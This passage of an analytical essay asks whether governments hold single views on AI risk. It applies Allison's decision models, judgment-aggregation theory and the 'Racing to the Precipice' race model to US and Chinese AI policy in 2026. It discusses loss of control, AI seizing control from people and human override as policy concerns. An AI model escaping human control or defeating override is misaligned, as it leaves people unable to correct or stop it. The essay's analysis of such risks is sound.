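A reader who doesn't know which model applies can still estimate how much the clause should count. For example, the reader may want to know whether the minister personally fears loss of control. The figures here are invented. If the minister's own judgement determines the text, the clause appears with probability 0.8 if the minister has the fear and 0.2 if not. If drafters copy old directives, the probability is 0.8 either way. If officials bargain and the minister is only the most influential of several participants, the probabilities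 are 0.6 and 0.4. A reader who thinks the three models equally likely should average the probabilities, which gives about 0.73 with the fear and 0.47 without it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Starting from even odds, this reader would become 61% confident that the minister has the fear, while one who assumed the first model, with a single rational chooser, would become 80% confident.

### The president chooses the players

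The best-known early attack on the bargaining model is *Are Bureaucracies Important?* by the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1972). He argued that the model obscures the power of the president, who appoints the heads of the departments, decides who may advise him, and can dismiss anyone who keeps disagreeing. The officials who bargain with the president are therefore not independent of him.

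Krasner also found that officials often did not take the positions their departments' interests would predict. In the missile crisis the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was much less warlike than the generals under him. In 1966 and 1967 he argued for diplomacy over Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military. Two of Kennedy's most important advisers in the crisis, his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to him and not to any department. When missiles based in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Kennedy's committee decided to bomb a missile site in response, but Kennedy overruled it.

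One objection to Allison concerns the ten-day delay in the flight that found the missiles. Allison blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the air force, but Krasner attributed only five days to the quarrel and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

Krasner also objected to the bargaining model on moral grounds. If nobody controls the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish a president for what it does, and presidents have a ready excuse. This is a good reason to dislike the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is false.

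Krasner conceded more to Allison on how organisations carry out decisions, and called the pages on the navy's conduct of the Cuban blockade the most chilling in Allison's book. Kennedy ordered the navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba, and it may not have done so promptly. The navy also used the blockade to practise against submarines, and was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before the president knew that his ships had met any.

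He argued that departments make policy when the president isn't paying attention. Readers of AI documents can use this as a practical test, though it probably favours his opponents. A president may care a great deal about one or two sentences in a strategy, such as the one naming the technology or the one banning ideological "tuning", but probably no president would read the paragraph on test data.

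### Are the models any good?

Twenty years later, *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the logic of the three models and concluded that all three needed rebuilding. Allison revised the book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition left some of the old conceptual problems unsolved.

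Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's rational actor is too simple. It seems to have one goal, considers only one moment, has no doubts about the facts, and ignores how the other side will respond. Real states can have several goals and still be rational. The Soviet Union might have put missiles in Cuba both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect Cuba. Missiles were a poor way to protect Cuba, but that doesn't prove that protecting it wasn't one of the goals. So when Allison's model fails to explain an event, a better model of a rational actor might succeed.

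They illustrated this with a small game. The United States can inspect Cuba intensively or casually, and the Soviet Union can send missiles or not. These are the payoffs to the United States:

| | Soviet Union sends missiles | Soviet Union doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

Washington wants to inspect closely if missiles are coming and to save the expense if they aren't. Moscow wants to send missiles only if nobody is looking closely. Whatever either side settles on, one of them would then want to change, so the only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. If *q* is the probability that Moscow sends missiles, Washington has no reason to prefer one kind of inspection when:

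*q* − (1 − *q*) = −*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 0.6. A perfectly unified and rational Soviet Union would therefore send missiles in some cases and not in others that looked the same. Erratic behaviour does not prove that a government is divided, and one that alternates between warning about AI and boasting about it may be trying to keep a rival uncertain.

Bendor and Hammond made two objections to the organisational model. Simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, as chess does with six kinds of piece, so a government run by routine needn't be predictable. Organisations can also be cleverer than the people in them. If several teams work independently on the same problem and each has probability *p* of solving it, the chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is:

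1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three offices each had a 50% chance of independently noticing a dangerous flaw in an AI system, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. A ministry may therefore know about a danger that most of its officials have missed, provided the office that found it can get others to listen.

Critics thought the bargaining model, which treats policy as the result of deals among officials, had too many variables to test. The model also fails to distinguish officials who want different things from those who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. The former tend to strike deals, whereas the latter may try to persuade each other first. Two ministries that both dread an AI disaster can argue bitterly over whether a proposed rule would prevent one, and an outsider could easily mistake this for a fight over budgets.

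### A vote that contradicts itself

Disagreement about facts can leave a government with no coherent view, even if every ministry reasons logically. Suppose three ministries must decide on a rule requiring tests of powerful AI systems. They agree that the rule is justified only if loss of control is plausible and the rule would make it less likely.

| | Is loss of control plausible? | Would the rule reduce it? | Is the rule justified? |
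|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Industry ministry | Yes | No | No |
| Science ministry | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row makes sense except the bottom one, which shows the majority vote. In that row, the government thinks the danger is plausible and that the rule would reduce it, but rejects the rule.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) showed that it isn't limited to majority voting. They proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any combination of logically consistent individual views, gives every member the same weight, and treats every statement in the same way.

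The three ministries show why. Two of them accept "loss of control is plausible", two accept "the rule would reduce it", and two accept "these are not both true". Since each statement has two supporters, a procedure that treats all ministries alike and all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, the government contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the government also contradicts itself, because rejecting "these are not both true" means holding that both of the other statements are true. Other theorists soon proved more powerful results, reviewed in Mongin (2018), *Judgment Aggregation*, but the original result is sufficient here.

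Governments publish coherent strategies, so they must be giving up one of the conditions. List and Pettit described several ways to do this, and each changes what a reader can infer from a published strategy.

- The group votes only on the reasons and lets the conclusion follow. The three ministries would then adopt the rule, although two of them think it unjustified.
- One person or office decides. The text is then coherent, but it contains that office's view.
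- The group endorses only what nearly everyone accepts. With two reasons and a conclusion to settle, a statement needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members to guarantee consistency. For three ministries that means all of them.

The last procedure resembles how NATO and many interagency groups write. In the example, no statement has unanimous support, so the strategy would not mention loss of control. A reader who took the omission as indifference would be wrong about two of the three ministries.

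The contradiction can also build up over time, because groups seldom settle everything at one meeting. A government might say in January that loss of control is plausible, say in June that testing would help, and decide in September not to require it. The same three ministries could have produced all three announcements without any of them changing its opinion. Journalists would probably report that the government had changed its mind or given in to industry, and either may have happened.

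Real ministries rarely vote, and a finance ministry can often block a rule that everyone else supports. The example shows that a strategy that describes a danger but does nothing about it may still be sincere, though it doesn't predict how often governments contradict themselves.

### Washington in 2026

There were several American views of AI risk in 2026. Trump's post on the day of his September summit with Xi suggested that he still opposed guardrails, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). The article also noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

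Five days later the White House presented the "super intelligence" order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His remark is evidence of how the White House likes to deal with companies, but hardly of how dangerous anyone there thinks the technology is, since officials could prefer an accord to regulation whether or not they were worried about AI.

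Other parts of the same government had expressed different views in writing. In a June memorandum, Trump made research on controllable systems a priority, five months after Hegseth had accepted "imperfect alignment" in his own memorandum. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI and for human override. Within Congress, two Republican chairmen were mainly worried about Chinese models, while Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. It is even riskier to write "Congress believes" than "the White House believes", because legislators can pass a statute while having opposite reasons for supporting it.

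The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic divided the executive branch more visibly. The company did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked much of this in March. In April the treasury secretary discussed the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model with the heads of large banks. Journalists also reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos.

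These events fit all three of Allison's models. A single rational government that wanted the best tools on its own terms might pressure a supplier while still using its products. On the organisational account, an agency that looks for weaknesses in software would want an AI model that is good at finding them, whatever the contracting officials were doing. On the bargaining account, Hegseth and the treasury secretary had different things to lose, and neither had won. The court ruling makes it harder to choose between these explanations, because agencies that kept dealing with Anthropic after March weren't necessarily defying the president.

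The dispute was about whether a company or the government decides what soldiers may do with a model, so it is poor evidence of whether officials fear losing control of AI. An official who feared this might insist on the government's authority as firmly as one who dismissed the risk.

Krasner's argument helps explain part of this. When Trump wanted the whole executive branch to change its vocabulary, it took him about a week to order it. He could presumably have settled the other disagreements too if he had thought them important enough. He left them alone, which suggests that he either had not noticed them or was not bothered by them, and neither would amount to an American position on AI risk.

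### China's ministries, army and companies

Specialists have long doubted that China acts as a single actor, though foreigners often treat it as one because one party runs it and officials seldom argue in public. In the 1980s Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China decided on large energy projects and found that ministries and provinces bargained for years. Many had the same formal rank and could not give each other orders, so a project stalled unless they agreed or someone at the very top intervened. This account became known as "fragmented authoritarianism".

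Chinese AI policy has some of the same features. The internet regulator published the second version of the framework that describes AI seizing control from people. The industry ministry promotes adoption and works closely with the universities that do much of the country's defence research. Under the 2017 plan, the state had named 15 private companies to lead particular fields by mid-2019. So some of the knowledge that policy depends on is held by firms whose founders talk about AGI much more freely than officials do.

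The division between diplomats and soldiers matters most for questions of war. In 2021 Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons must stay under human control, and warned of strategic miscalculation. Around the same time, the army was reportedly refusing to put the risks of military AI on the agenda for its talks with the Pentagon. The foreign ministry cannot overrule the army, which answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission. It is unclear whether China's civilian AI rules apply to the army, since its general data rules don't. A strict Chinese regulation on chatbots is therefore almost no evidence of how the army would handle a targeting system.

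The case against fragmentation is that Xi has centralised power. He leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission. The Party abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and turned several of the groups that coordinate ministries into more powerful commissions under its own leadership. In 2023 it set up another commission to direct science and technology. Xi has also removed many of the army's most senior generals. When ministries disagree, it is now clearer to officials that his view matters most.

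This is good reason to think Xi can settle an argument, but weaker reason to think he has settled many. Like an American president, he has limited time, and officials who fear him may wait for instructions or hide behind his words. Xi asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" at a Politburo session in 2018, and used the same phrase at another in 2025. Between those sessions, researchers went from language models that few people had heard of to systems that hold conversations and write software. Since the phrase stayed the same through that change, it probably isn't a detailed judgement about the danger. Each ministry can repeat it and interpret it to suit its own concerns, so five ministries using it should count as only one piece of evidence about Xi, and it reveals very little about what the ministries think.

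Both accounts may be right about different things. It is fairly safe to say that "China" wants technology that foreigners can't cut off, because Xi is in control, he has said so often, and ministries have spent money on it. It is much less safe to say that "China" fears losing control of AI. Some civilian experts clearly fear this, and at least two officers have written about it, but most of the published military literature doesn't discuss it.

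### When the shorthand is good enough

Writers on international politics cannot name every office involved, and "the government" is accurate enough in at least three situations.

Sometimes a single office makes the decision. Trump's renaming order is an example, and other departments' views, such as the Energy Department's, matter little in interpreting it. But the order is evidence of only one man's view, which the government may not keep after he leaves office.

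Sometimes the agencies agree, or disagree in a way that still produces a consistent majority view. List and Pettit describe a condition that guarantees this consistency. The members can stand in a single line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all at one end and those who reject it are all at the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's views are then exactly those of the member in the middle, so "the government's view" has a precise meaning. The three ministries in the example can't form such a line, because the defence ministry would have to stand between the others on the two reasons and at one end on the conclusion. They could if the industry ministry changed its mind about whether the rule would work.

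Sometimes only what a government does matters. An American company that wants to sell chips to China must obey the export controls whether the White House, the Commerce Department or Congress pushed hardest for them. Despite their criticism, Bendor and Hammond accepted that treating a state as one actor can be useful, because it frees researchers to study how states respond to each other.

Describing a government as having a single view is least reliable when someone uses it to infer a belief from a text, or to infer from a decision how it was carried out. Kennedy decided on a blockade, but Soviet captains met the blockade as the navy carried it out. Similarly, if a government promises that humans will be able to override an AI system, how the override works will depend on what engineers build and what sergeants practise.

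### A race between single-minded teams

In most models of an AI race, each competitor is a single decision-maker. One of the best known is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first appeared in 2013. Several teams try to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, and more care slows it down. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI turns out safe. If the AI isn't safe, everyone gets nothing. People who apply the model to the United States and China treat each country as one team.

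Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by *d*, measured so that one unit of care costs one unit of capability. Hostility, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as disaster. If the leader's level of care is *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below *s* − *d*. That gamble is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gambles if *es* is greater than *d*, and the most care that the leader can afford is:

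*s* = *d* / *e*

The leader takes full care if its lead, *d*, is larger than the hostility, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.6 and the chance of a disaster for everyone is 40%. If hostility rises to 1, care falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The idea that a narrow lead discourages caution does not depend on states being unitary. It requires only that whoever sets the pace wants to win, and the head of a company can want that as much as a president. But the relevant lead may be over a domestic rival rather than a foreign one. Suppose that the best American company is 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese one but only 0.05 ahead of an American rival, and that hostility between all of them is 0.5. The leader could then exercise care of only 0.1, whereas a two-country model would predict 0.6. Treating the United States as one team would therefore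 make the race look much safer than it was.

The conclusion about hostility still holds, but in a weaker form. A summit may make two presidents less hostile, but it reduces the danger only if the presidents, or people who obey them, decide how carefully companies test their models. The paper also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, but this applies only if the knowledge reaches the people who decide how much risk to take. If an intelligence agency learns of a Chinese breakthrough and tells only the president, the news will not affect a laboratory's testing schedule unless he acts on it.

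The model's precise level of care doesn't apply to a real country, because no one there chooses it. Company engineers, government testers and military buyers each contribute some, and the total may be more or less than any of them intended. In the model, safety rules are missing because countries fear their rivals. But in the voting example, a majority of the three ministries accepted each statement justifying a rule, and the ministries still rejected the rule. They would have done so even if no other country had been building AI.
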